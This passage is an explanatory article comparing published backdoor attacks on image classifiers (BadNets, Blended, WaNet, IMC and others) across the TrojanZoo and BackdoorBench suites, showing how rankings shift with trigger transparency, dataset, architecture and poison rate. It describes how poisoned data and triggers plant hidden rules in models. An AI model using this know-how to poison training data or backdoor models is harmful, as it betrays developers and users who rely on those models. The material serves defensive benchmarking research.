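# How backdoor attack rankings change with dataset, architecture, poison rate and training recipe

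## What does it mean to say that one backdoor attack is stronger than another?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described the best-known early version, BadNets, in 2017. They worked on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and most comparisons of attacks still use image classifiers.

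Backdoor attacks are a practical worry because developers train classifiers on pictures scraped from the web or download networks trained by strangers, and they cannot fully check either. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organizations that feared tampered training data more than any other attack on machine learning.

Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with a few older ones, on datasets and networks they choose. Benchmark suites repeat these comparisons under shared conditions, but the ranking still depends on the dataset, the network, the share of training data that is poisoned and how the victim trains the model. Interpreting these differences requires knowing what the rankings measure.

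### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Suppose an attacker picks 2,500 of the training pictures, none of them airplanes, pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of each one, and changes its label to "airplane". The victim doesn't know about this and trains a network on all 50,000 pictures in the usual way.

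If the attack works, the network has learned to recognize ten kinds of object and also to label pictures with a white square in the corner as "airplane". Airplane is the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to pictures with the trigger.

To measure the result, an evaluator first runs the 10,000 untouched test pictures through the network. Say it gets 9,300 right. The evaluator then pastes the square onto the 9,000 test pictures that do not show airplanes. Say the network calls 8,550 of them airplanes, still gives 360 their true class, and puts the other 90 in some third class. Four quantities describe the experiment:

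- Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered test images. Here 8,550 ÷ 9,000 = 95%.
- Clean accuracy = test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly ÷ all test images without a trigger. Here 9,300 ÷ 10,000 = 93%.
- Robust accuracy = triggered test images that the model still assigns to their true class ÷ all triggered test images. Here 360 ÷ 9,000 = 4%.
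- Poison rate = training images that the attacker altered ÷ all training images. Here 2,500 ÷ 50,000 = 5%.

When people call one attack stronger than another without further comment, they nearly always mean that it has the higher ASR.

Robust accuracy matters mostly when the victim uses a defense, which is any procedure meant to keep a backdoor out or remove it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022), a benchmark suite, introduced robust accuracy alongside the two usual measures and points out that ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than 100%. In the example they add up to 99%, and the other 1% is the 90 pictures that were assigned to a third class. A defense can reduce ASR to zero and still leave a model that misclassifies a picture of a cat with the trigger as a frog. The extended edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap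 between the sum and 100% grows with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on a dataset with 200 classes.

The rule about the sum holds in general only if the evaluator leaves out real airplanes, because an actual airplane with a white square on it, correctly classified, would count towards both ASR and robust accuracy. Not every evaluator seems to leave them out. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), another large suite, reports that attacks which fail completely on a ten-class dataset score close to 10%, and that one attack scores 0.98% on a dataset with 100 classes. A network that ignored the trigger would produce figures like these if pictures of the target class stayed in the count. So an ASR of 10% in one table and of 0% in another may both mean that the attack had no effect.

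### What ASR leaves out

An attack that succeeds every time but ruins the network's ordinary performance is of little use, since the victim would notice and discard the network. In their main comparisons, Pang and colleagues therefore tune every attack until it lowers clean accuracy by less than 3%, then compare ASR. The drop is often small anyway. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), found that backdoors lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in almost all of their settings, and by about two points in the worst. Where the differences are that small, researchers can use clean accuracy to decide which attacks to compare and ASR to rank them.

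Ties are common at the top, where several attacks reach 100% ASR. Pang and colleagues break ties by how confident the network is when it gives the attacker's answer, counting the attack with higher confidence as stronger. Most other tables have no tiebreak.

The visibility of the trigger also matters. A white square is easy to spot, and an attacker might accept a lower ASR in exchange for a trigger that nobody sees. TrojanZoo varies visibility through trigger transparency, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the patch is opaque, and close to 1 it is almost invisible. (The paper's mixing formula implies the reverse, with 0 leaving the picture untouched, but the experiments make sense only on the first reading, because the attacks weaken as the number rises.) Transparency affected ASR much more than patch size did, so an ASR figure means little unless we know how visible the trigger was.

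The poison rate is the usual measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that it is a bad measure for comparing attacks, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset. One percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, while one percent of a set twice that size is 1,000. It is not obvious whether a fair comparison should hold the percentage or the number of poisoned images constant.

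### What the attacker controls

In the example the attacker changed labels as well as pictures. That is a dirty-label attack, and its weakness is plain enough: anyone who leafs through the training set may come across a frog with a white square that somebody has labeled "airplane". In a clean-label attack the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels as they were. An inspector then finds airplanes labeled as airplanes. The price is that the network can learn to recognize these pictures from the airplane itself and has less reason to rely on the trigger. (The poison rate also cannot exceed the share of that one class in the data.)

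Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several methods described as "clean" often leave visible distortions in the images. In one of their examples, from a poisoning attack that uses no trigger, a cat is no longer recognizable as a cat.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker influences the training process directly. The attacker in the CIFAR-10 example only supplied data, which makes it a data-poisoning attack. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs or alters the training process, for instance as a firm paid to train a customer's model or as someone who uploads a finished network for others to download. This attacker has a considerable advantage because they can adjust the trigger and the network to suit each other, but benchmark tables routinely list both kinds of attack in the same column.

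Nine attacks recur in BackdoorBench:

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Labels of the altered images | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch, the same in every image | Changed | Data |
| Blended | A second picture, laid faintly over the whole image | Changed | Data |
| LC (label-consistent) | A visible patch, on images that are also slightly distorted | Unchanged | Data |
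| SIG | Faint wave-like stripes across the whole image | Unchanged | Data |
| LF (low-frequency) | A smooth pattern without sharp edges, across the whole image | Changed | Data |
| SSBA | Nearly invisible noise that encodes a string of text, different in each image | Changed | Data |
| Input-aware | A pattern that a second network generates for each image, often plainly visible | Changed | Data and training |
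| WaNet | A slight warping, as if the photograph were printed on bent paper | Changed | Data and training |
| BppAttack | A coarser palette of colors | Changed | Data and training |

Wu and colleagues class the last four as sample-specific, meaning that the trigger differs from image to image. SSBA and Input-aware tailor a new pattern to each image. WaNet and BppAttack apply the same operation to every image, so the pixel changes differ only because the images do.

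*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) still uses LC, SIG, Input-aware and WaNet as baselines, and its code builds on BackdoorBench.

Pang and colleagues assume a different attacker, who publishes a trained network that other developers build into their own systems. Even in their version of BadNets, the attacker retrains a clean network on triggered pictures and passes it on. Three of their other seven attacks differ mainly in the trigger. TNN uses a patch with a fixed shape and position, whose pattern the attacker tunes to excite neurons that ordinary pictures rarely excite. RB uses a trigger that looks like another picture reflected in a window pane. TB puts the patch at a random position in each training picture, so that the backdoor should work wherever the patch later appears.

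In LB, ABE and IMC, the attacker works mainly on the network. LB ties the trigger to the network's internal representation of the target class, so that the backdoor is more likely to survive when someone adapts the network to a new task. ABE trains the network to represent triggered and clean inputs similarly, which is meant to hinder defenses. IMC optimizes the trigger and the network together. ESB instead adds a small module to the network that overrides the output whenever it recognizes the trigger. The attacker must therefore be able to change the network's structure as well as its weights.

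You also can't tell from an attack's name exactly what was tested. TB in TrojanZoo and Blended in BackdoorBench both go back to the 2017 paper on targeted backdoors by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, but TrojanZoo uses a patch that moves around and BackdoorBench uses a faint overlay on the whole picture. If TB does badly in one table and Blended does well in the other, the results don't contradict each other, because the triggers are different.

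### The datasets

Four datasets besides CIFAR-10 are common, including CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, as CIFAR-10 does, but it has 100 classes, so there are 500 images per class instead of 5,000. TrojanZoo uses CIFAR-100 images of 32 by 32 pixels, while both editions of BackdoorBench list them at 64 by 64, so the two suites' CIFAR-100 results come from inputs of different sizes. GTSRB has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, at 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, or 500 per class, at 64 by 64 pixels.

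The fifth is a subset of ImageNet, the large photograph collection, that Pang and colleagues cut down to ten classes. Their summary of the datasets doesn't include its number of training pictures. Its resolution, 224 by 224 pixels, sets it apart. A 3 by 3 patch covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only about 0.02% of a picture in this subset.

The datasets also differ in how hard they are to learn. In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, a PreAct-ResNet18 network trained without any attack reaches a clean accuracy of 98.11% on the traffic signs, 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 70.97% on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the dataset can therefore change the number of classes, the image size, the number of examples per class and the difficulty of the task, usually several at once.

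### The suites

Five studies supply most of the evidence on how attacks compare. The table gives their scope.

| Study | Attacks compared | Datasets | Networks | Amount of poison | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, TrojanZoo | 8 | 5 | 3 families: VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | 1% by default for BadNets | 12 defenses; 10 models per setting |
| Wu and colleagues, BackdoorBench, 2022 edition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 9 defenses; 8,000 evaluations |
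| Wu and colleagues, BackdoorBench, 2024 edition | 12 | 4 | 4, including ViT-B/16 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 16 defenses; 11,492 evaluations |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021 | 4 in the main comparison, 2 of them without a trigger | CIFAR-10 for the baselines | AlexNet and ResNet variants | 5 to 800 images in the baselines | 100 trials per attack |
| Abad and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% | 11,120 backdoored models; 5 repeats |

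Most of the networks are convolutional and scan a picture with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares and relates them to one another. BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo both implement more methods than they evaluate. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, for example, implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses but evaluates 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defenses.

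The large totals contain far fewer rankings of the attacks than evaluations. A benchmark cell is one combination of attack, dataset, network, poison rate, training recipe and defense. The recipe covers the victim's training choices, such as the optimizer and the number of passes through the data. The 8,000 evaluations of 2022 form a complete grid of 8 attacks, 4 datasets, 5 networks, 5 poison rates and 10 defense options (nine defenses and no defense). Only 800 of them have no defense. These cover 100 settings, each of which gives one ranking of the eight attacks.

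The 2024 grid is incomplete. Testing 12 attacks against 16 defenses and with no defense, at 5 poison rates on 4 datasets and 4 networks, would fill 16,320 cells, but Wu and colleagues count 11,492, or about 70%. Some of the missing cells probably could not exist, because three of the defenses need batch normalization, which not every network has, but these are too few to explain the whole gap. Anyone who averages an attack's scores over this grid should first check that the other attacks have results in the same cells.

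TrojanZoo does not cover every combination of dataset and architecture either. It lists clean baseline models from all three network families for CIFAR-10, but only a ResNet for each of the other four datasets.

The study by Abad and colleagues is the most lopsided of all. They trained many BadNets models by varying the size, position and color of the patch, but ran SSBA and WaNet on only two datasets. Those two attacks account for 320 of the 11,120 models (2 attacks, 2 datasets, 4 networks, 4 rates, 5 repeats), so the study covers BadNets thoroughly but offers only a modest comparison with other attacks. It also covers only transfer learning, where the victim retrains part of a network already trained on other pictures. Abad and colleagues therefore answer a different question from Wu and colleagues, who trained every network from scratch for BackdoorBench in 2022.

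Published success rates don't show which of two attacks is stronger if the attacks were tested under different conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the clearest demonstration. They first reproduced the original experiments for the four attacks they study as faithfully as they could. Two of the four are backdoor attacks, both clean-label. The first, which comes from the same line of work as LC, succeeded in 86% of trials, and the second, the hidden trigger backdoor, in 69%. But the 86% came from 500 altered pictures, a 3 by 3 patch and a narrow ResNet trained from scratch, while the 69% came from 800 altered pictures, an 8 by 8 patch and a variant of AlexNet, an older network, with only its last layer retrained. The 17-point gap could be due to the attacks or to any of these differences, and Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that the baselines are not a fair comparison.

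### When the order reverses

Suppose now that the conditions are the same for everyone. Here are two invented attacks on two invented datasets, with the same network, the same poison rate and no defense:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95% | 60% |
| Attack B | 85% | 80% |

Attack A is stronger by 10 points on the first dataset, and B is stronger by 20 on the second. Both attacks score lower on the second dataset, but that alone would not change the ranking. If B had dropped to 50%, A would still lead. The order reverses because A loses 35 points and B loses only 5. Papers tend to report findings like "attack A is much weaker on dataset 2", but readers also need the other attacks' scores on that dataset to know whether the ranking has changed.

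Averaging across datasets doesn't settle which attack is stronger, because the result depends on how the datasets are weighted. The plain average is 77.5% for A and 82.5% for B, but it weights the two datasets equally, and nothing in the table justifies that choice. If dataset 1 has weight w and dataset 2 has weight 1 − w, then A averages 60 + 35w and B averages 80 + 5w, so A is ahead when w exceeds two thirds. Someone who expects that much of their data to resemble dataset 1 would be right to rank A first.

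An attack dominates the others when it does at least as well as each of them in every tested setting and better in some. No choice of positive weights can then put another attack ahead of it, so it is stronger without qualification. If A had scored 95% and 82%, for example, it would dominate B. Neither attack in the table dominates the other, so which one is stronger depends on the dataset.

Dominance is relative to a list of settings and rivals, so adding a dataset, network or competing attack can end it. Losing in a single setting by a tenth of a point also ends it, even though two runs of the same attack can easily differ by more than that. Dominance can be judged on several measures at once. An attack with a higher ASR but lower clean accuracy than its rival does not dominate it, and which of the two is preferable depends on how far clean accuracy can fall before the victim becomes suspicious.

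Where no attack dominates, Kendall's tau can still measure how far two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of attacks that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. (Ties require an adjusted formula.) Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, so if two neighbors trade places and nothing else moves, tau is (27 − 1) ÷ 28, or about 0.93. The invented table has only one pair, which flips, so tau is −1. Tau ignores the size of the gap between success rates. A swap between attacks at 99.8% and 99.9% lowers it as much as a swap between attacks at 20% and 95%, so tau is best read next to the success rates.

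## Does the ranking change from one dataset to another?

The ranking does change from one dataset to another, but less than the most striking evidence suggests. Pang and colleagues ran TrojanZoo's eight attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and their ten-class subset of ImageNet, and one attack went from last place to first. But they used a different trigger on ImageNet, and most of the change in ranking disappears when the triggers match.

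### Eight attacks on three datasets

The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over ten models per setting. A trigger with transparency 0.8 is faint, and one with transparency 0 is opaque.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3 by 3, transparency 0.8 | CIFAR-100, 3 by 3, transparency 0.8 | ImageNet subset, 3 by 3, opaque | ImageNet subset, 7 by 7, transparency 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.6 |
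| LB | 100.0 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 11.4 |
| TNN | 91.5 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 11.6 |
| ABE | 74.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 12.0 |
| BadNets | 72.4 | 64.5 | 90.0 | 11.4 |
| RB | 52.1 | 42.8 | 94.6 | 11.2 |
| TB | 11.5 | 23.4 | 82.8 | 11.4 |
| ESB | 10.3 | 1.0 | 100.0 | no result |

The order is practically the same on the two CIFAR datasets. IMC and LB tie on CIFAR-10, IMC leads by a point on CIFAR-100, and the other six attacks keep their places. Kendall's tau, adjusted for the tie, is 0.98. The scores change a fair amount from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (RB loses 9.3 points and TB gains 11.9), but the gaps between the attacks are wide enough to preserve the order. TB is still 19 points behind RB on CIFAR-100.

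The ranking is very different in the opaque ImageNet column. ESB rises from 1.0% on CIFAR-100 to 100%, and ABE drops from fourth place to last. Of the 28 pairs of attacks, 11 reverse order between these two columns: ESB overtakes all seven other attacks; ABE falls behind BadNets, RB and TB; and RB overtakes BadNets. Tau is (17 − 11) ÷ 28, or about 0.21.

Seven of the 11 reversals involve ESB. Without it, 4 of the remaining 21 pairs reverse, and tau rises to 13 ÷ 21, or about 0.62. One of those four reversals hardly counts, since TB leads ABE by only 0.2 points. ESB's first place is also less impressive than it looks. It beats IMC by 1.6 points on ASR, but the network gives the attacker's answer with an average confidence of 0.50 under ESB and 1.0 under IMC.

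In the last column IMC reaches 96.6%, and every other attack with a result scores between 11.2% and 12.0%. An attack that does nothing scores about 10% on a ten-class dataset by TrojanZoo's way of counting, so these six attacks have essentially failed and their order is noise. LB beats TNN in the first three columns and loses to it by 0.2 points in the fourth. By the strict definition, LB therefore doesn't dominate TNN, but that loss should be treated as noise. IMC does at least as well as every attack except ESB in all four columns.

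### The trigger changed along with the dataset

The two CIFAR columns use a faint trigger, while the ImageNet column that produced the reversals uses an opaque one. Transparency sets how much of the original picture shows through the patch:

patched pixel = transparency × original pixel + (1 − transparency) × trigger pixel

If the trigger is white (255) and the pixel underneath is dark gray (100), a transparency of 0.8 changes the pixel to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a slightly lighter gray. A transparency of 0 makes it pure white. This calculation follows the text by Pang and colleagues, because their printed formula swaps the two weights.

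The comparison therefore changes two things at once. Fortunately the same paper contains most of what one needs to separate them. A later experiment, on moving backdoored models from one dataset to another, includes a control in which the models stay on CIFAR-10 and the trigger is an opaque 3 by 3 patch. It covers five of the attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transparency 0.8 | CIFAR-10, opaque | ImageNet subset, opaque |
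|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| LB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| TNN | 91.5 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| RB | 52.1 | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| BadNets | 72.4 | 94.5 | 90.0 |

On CIFAR-10, RB trails BadNets by 20 points when the trigger is faint and leads it by 5.5 points when the trigger is opaque. Trigger opacity alone can therefore explain RB's rise on ImageNet. When both datasets use the opaque patch, no pair among these five attacks reverses order between CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. Four attacks that tie at 100% on CIFAR-10 spread out slightly on the ImageNet subset.

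(There is some doubt about the 52.1%. In an experiment on fine-tuning, Pang and colleagues list untuned baselines that match the first column to the decimal for the other four attacks, but RB appears there with 79.2%. That would put it above BadNets and ABE even with a faint trigger. They don't explain the difference.)

For ESB, ABE and TB, the nearest equivalent is the undefended baseline in the paper's defense experiments. The dataset and trigger were presumably the same or nearly so, because the baseline ASRs for BadNets (93.3%), TNN (99.9%) and RB (99.8%) are very close to the opaque CIFAR-10 results. In the same baseline, TB has an ASR of 96.7% and ABE has 95.3%. ESB must have started at 100%, because one defense lowered its ASR by 100 points.

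A fourth dataset, VGGFace2, contains face photographs. The TrojanZoo experiments use it with 20 classes at 224 by 224 pixels. With an opaque 25 by 25 patch, ESB scores 100%, IMC 98.4%, LB 98.1%, TNN 97.3%, RB 92.3%, TB 88.8%, BadNets 85.6% and ABE 72.7%.

With these figures it is possible to compare rankings of all eight attacks across datasets and across triggers:

| Rankings compared | Triggers | Reversed pairs out of 28 | Tau, adjusted for ties |
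|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Faint on both | 0 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet subset and VGGFace2 | Opaque on both | 1 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet subset | Opaque on both (presumed for CIFAR-10) | 2 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 | Faint and opaque (presumed) | 9 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet subset | Faint and opaque | 11 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 and VGGFace2 | Faint and opaque | 12 | 0.14 |

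On CIFAR-10, switching between an opaque and a faint trigger reverses the order of nine pairs of attacks. Changing the dataset while keeping the trigger opaque reverses one or two. The well-known change in ranking between datasets is therefore mostly an effect of trigger transparency. ESB's jump in the ranking is entirely due to transparency, because it scores 100% with an opaque trigger on all three datasets and fails with a faint one on both CIFAR datasets.

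One reversal does look like a real effect of the dataset. ABE is ahead of BadNets by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100 with the faint trigger, and by 2.0 on CIFAR-10 with the stronger one. But it is 7.4 points behind on the ImageNet subset and 12.9 behind on VGGFace2. The order depends on picture size, and the trigger's transparency doesn't change it. The cause is unclear. ABE has to train the network to represent triggered and clean pictures similarly, which may reduce ASR more on detailed photographs, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

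### Is it the number of classes?

Pang and colleagues explain the effect of the dataset differently. They argue that more classes make an attack harder because the attacker must push pictures from every class into the target class. Their example is BadNets, which falls from 72.4% on CIFAR-10 to 64.5% on CIFAR-100.

Six of the eight attacks fit this, losing between 1.2 and 9.3 points. ESB also drops, from 10.3% to 1.0%, but an attack that does nothing would score about 10% with 10 classes and 1% with 100, so this drop isn't evidence either way. TB barely works on CIFAR-10 (11.5%) but does better on CIFAR-100 (23.4%). The two datasets also differ in more than the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, and the clean network is right only 74% of the time on it, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10.

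With transparency 0.8 on both datasets, LB scores 100% on CIFAR-10 but 11.4% on the ImageNet subset. The number of classes can't explain this gap, because both datasets have ten. The general difficulty of the task can't explain it either, because the clean network reaches 92.4% on the ImageNet subset and LB still scored 97.8% on CIFAR-100.

The share of the picture that the trigger covers did change. A 3 by 3 patch covers 0.88% of a CIFAR-10 picture, while a 7 by 7 patch covers only 0.10% of a picture from the ImageNet subset (49 of 50,176 pixels). To cover the same share as on CIFAR-10, the patch would have to measure 21 by 21.

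ImageNet pictures are seven times as wide and seven times as high as CIFAR pictures, so a 7 by 7 trigger on ImageNet has the same relative size as a single pixel on CIFAR. Pang and colleagues report that all attacks fail with a one-pixel trigger at transparency 0.8, which is why they leave that size out of their plot of trigger sizes. At the same relative size and transparency, every attack except IMC therefore fails on both datasets. IMC works on the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10. It adjusts the trigger's pattern during training, and it probably matters that it has 49 pixels to adjust on ImageNet and only one on CIFAR-10.

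Relative size can't fully explain the results either. An opaque 3 by 3 patch covers only 0.02% of a picture in the ImageNet subset, yet every attack scores above 82% with it. Opacity evidently compensates for small size, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, one opaque pixel is often enough for an ASR above 95%, while on the ImageNet subset every attack fails with a single pixel at transparency 0.3. That pixel is fainter and also covers a far smaller share of the picture, and the paper attributes the failure to the combination of transparency and data complexity.

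### Why trigger strength changes the order

Attacks lose different numbers of points as their triggers become fainter or smaller, so their order can change. Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying trigger size and transparency separately.

At transparency 0.8, enlarging the patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%. RB was the exception, with a gain of over 30%. Its trigger has to look like the reflection of another picture, and a larger patch makes this easier.

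Transparency mattered much more, and its effect varied widely between attacks. With a 3 by 3 patch, most attacks declined sharply once transparency passed 0.6, and TB's success rate was down to about 10% at 0.8. ESB worked only near 0, because its added module has to recognize the trigger precisely before it can override the network's answer. LB and IMC were barely affected. LB trains the network on its internal representation of the target class, and IMC adapts the trigger and the network to each other. Pang and colleagues suspect that this compensates for a faint trigger. LB's collapse on the ImageNet subset shows that its tolerance has limits, since it tolerated a transparency of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 with a patch that covered nine times as much of the picture as on the ImageNet subset.

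IMC and BadNets differ in more than whether the trigger is adapted, so Pang and colleagues tested the effect of adapting it with three versions of BadNets: one with a fixed trigger, one that optimizes the trigger before training, and one that optimizes the trigger and network together. At transparency 0.9, joint optimization improved ASR by over 60% compared with the fixed trigger. This explains why faint triggers favor attackers who control the training process. Those attackers have little to gain with an opaque trigger, since even plain BadNets scores 94.5% on CIFAR-10.

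Wu and colleagues ran similar tests for BackdoorBench in 2024, on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, and found that most attacks are sensitive to one or two settings:

| Attack | Setting varied | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Bits in the color palette, from 3 to 7 | Fewer bits change the picture more and raise ASR |
| LC | Visibility of the patch, from 0.1 to 1 | ASR falls considerably below 0.2 |
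| SIG, Input-aware | Two settings each | The two effects add up |
| WaNet | Mainly the size of the warping grid | The other setting matters only once the grid size reaches a certain level |
| TrojanNN (TrojanZoo's TNN) | Mainly the number of neurons the attack targets | The other setting matters only once this number is high enough |

They also varied the patch size of BadNets and the blending ratio of Blended, again with a strong effect on ASR.

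Benchmarks usually run each attack at one default strength, but there is no agreed way to match a reduction in color depth to a patch size. If one benchmark runs BppAttack at 5 bits and another at 4, BppAttack may rank higher in the second even though the method is the same. A fair comparison would set all attacks to the same visibility on a common measure and then compare ASR. Wu and colleagues measure visibility with several image-quality scores, but they do so in a separate analysis and don't adjust their ASR ranking for it.

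ASR also depends on the trigger's strength at test time. Wu and colleagues trained networks on Blended and SIG triggers at one strength and tested them at others, and stronger test triggers generally had higher ASR. An attacker can therefore poison the data with a faint trigger that is hard to notice, then use a stronger one on the trained network. A table that uses the same strength for training and testing will understate what such an attack can do.

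### Is size more important than the poison rate?

Abad and colleagues say that it is. They set the width and height of a BadNets patch to 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's, and varied the poison rate from 0.5% to 2%. The ranges are comparable because the patch's area and the number of poisoned images each grow fourfold. Enlarging the patch sometimes raised the ASR abruptly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AlexNet had an ASR of around 10% with patches of 4% or 6%, and up to 80% with a patch of 8%. At a poison rate of 1%, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% raised a ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

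This appears to contradict the TrojanZoo result that trigger size makes little difference, perhaps partly because the two studies tested different sizes. A square with sides 4% to 8% of the picture's width covers 0.16% to 0.64% of its area. TrojanZoo's patches, from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, cover 0.39% to 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture. If ASR rises steeply at small sizes and then levels off, Abad and colleagues mostly measured the steep part and Pang and colleagues the flat part. All one-pixel triggers failed at transparency 0.8, which fits this explanation.

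The training differed too. In TrojanZoo the attacker retrains the network, whereas Abad and colleagues froze most of a pretrained network, and a small patch may have too little effect on the frozen features for the attack to work. Their claim holds for BadNets under those conditions, but extending it to IMC would be risky because IMC was already at 100% with a faint 3 by 3 patch.

### Experiments that keep the trigger the same

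Abad and colleagues set the patch size as a percentage of the picture, so their patches cover the same share on every dataset. That removes the problem with the ImageNet comparison, but the ranking of corner and middle positions for BadNets patches still reverses between datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% worked better in a corner than in the middle. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the middle worked, while patches in the corners mostly had an ASR of around 0%, or up to 40% for a green patch of the largest size.

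The proposed reason is that objects are centered in MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures but not in Tiny ImageNet ones. This explains why a patch in the middle does badly on the first two datasets, where it competes with the object, but it doesn't really explain why corner patches fail on Tiny ImageNet. The effect of the patch's color also depends on the dataset. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST picture does little because the background is already black.

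Wu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a network trained with a BadNets patch in the top left corner also reacted to the patch in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. A network can thus learn somewhat different rules from the same patch on different datasets, and the usual ASR would miss this because it is measured with the patch in its original place.

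Few papers, even recent ones, compare several attacks while changing only the dataset. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests BadNets with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a MobileNet on GTSRB and a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, but tests WaNet, Input-aware and BppAttack with a PreAct-ResNet18 on all three. If BadNets and WaNet swapped places between datasets, the change in BadNets's network might be the reason. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by using BackdoorBench's published ViT-B/16 models throughout. But its choice of attacks depended on which models were available for download, and only WaNet, SSBA and TrojanNN cover all three of its datasets, which is too few attacks to say much about a ranking.

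The most useful recent figures come from Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, who compare seven attacks at equal poison rates. They use a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet they use Swin-L, a large vision transformer, so those results differ in network as well. Three of the attacks are new here. Adaptive-Blend is a variant of Blended whose poisoned images are harder to tell apart from clean ones inside the network. WaveAttack hides its trigger in the fine detail of the picture. DSA, which Wang and colleagues propose themselves, generates a separate trigger for each picture and aims to move it to where clean pictures are rare. These are the ASRs in percent at a poison rate of 1% and without a defense:

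| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 97.2 | 100 |
| DSA | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| WaveAttack | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Blended | 97.4 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 92.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| SSBA | 84.1 | 91.7 | 86.3 |
| BppAttack | 12.8 | 43.9 | 8.7 |

WaveAttack is best left out of the comparison between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB because its clean accuracy and ASR are identical on the two datasets at 1%, and again at 0.5%, which looks like a copying error. Among the other six attacks, only Blended and Adaptive-Blend change places, and tau is 0.83. DSA's rank deserves some caution because its inventors ran the test, but excluding it still leaves that one reversal.

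At a poison rate of 0.5%, the six attacks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At 5% tau falls to 0.30, mainly because Adaptive-Blend moves from last place to second. But the scores are also closer together at 5%. All six attacks score between 95.4% and 100% on both datasets, so a difference of a point or two can move an attack several places.

The weaker attacks' results also contradict the idea that more classes mean a lower ASR. GTSRB has 43 classes, yet SSBA and BppAttack have a higher ASR there than on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of both 1% and 0.5%, while BadNets and Blended lose a few points at 1%. SSBA and BppAttack achieve this with fewer poisoned images, since 1% of the GTSRB training set is 392 images and 1% of CIFAR-10's is 500. BppAttack's low scores may have a separate cause, because it was designed for an attacker who controls training, and Wang and colleagues used the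 same victim training procedure for every attack.

An attack's success rate can change a lot between datasets even when its rank doesn't. At a poison rate of 0.5%, SSBA ranks fifth of six on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but it succeeds 48.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 86.2% on GTSRB.

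## Does the victim's architecture change which attack looks strongest?

The victim's architecture does change which attack looks strongest, apparently more than the dataset does. In TrojanZoo, changing the dataset while keeping the trigger opaque reversed the order of one or two of 28 pairs of attacks. In the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, switching from PreAct-ResNet18 to another network reversed between 5 and 12 of 28 pairs, with the dataset and poison rate unchanged. The two suites run different attacks, so the comparison is rough. Some of the BackdoorBench networks also learned the task much better than others, so architecture may not explain all of the reversals.

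### Eight attacks on five networks

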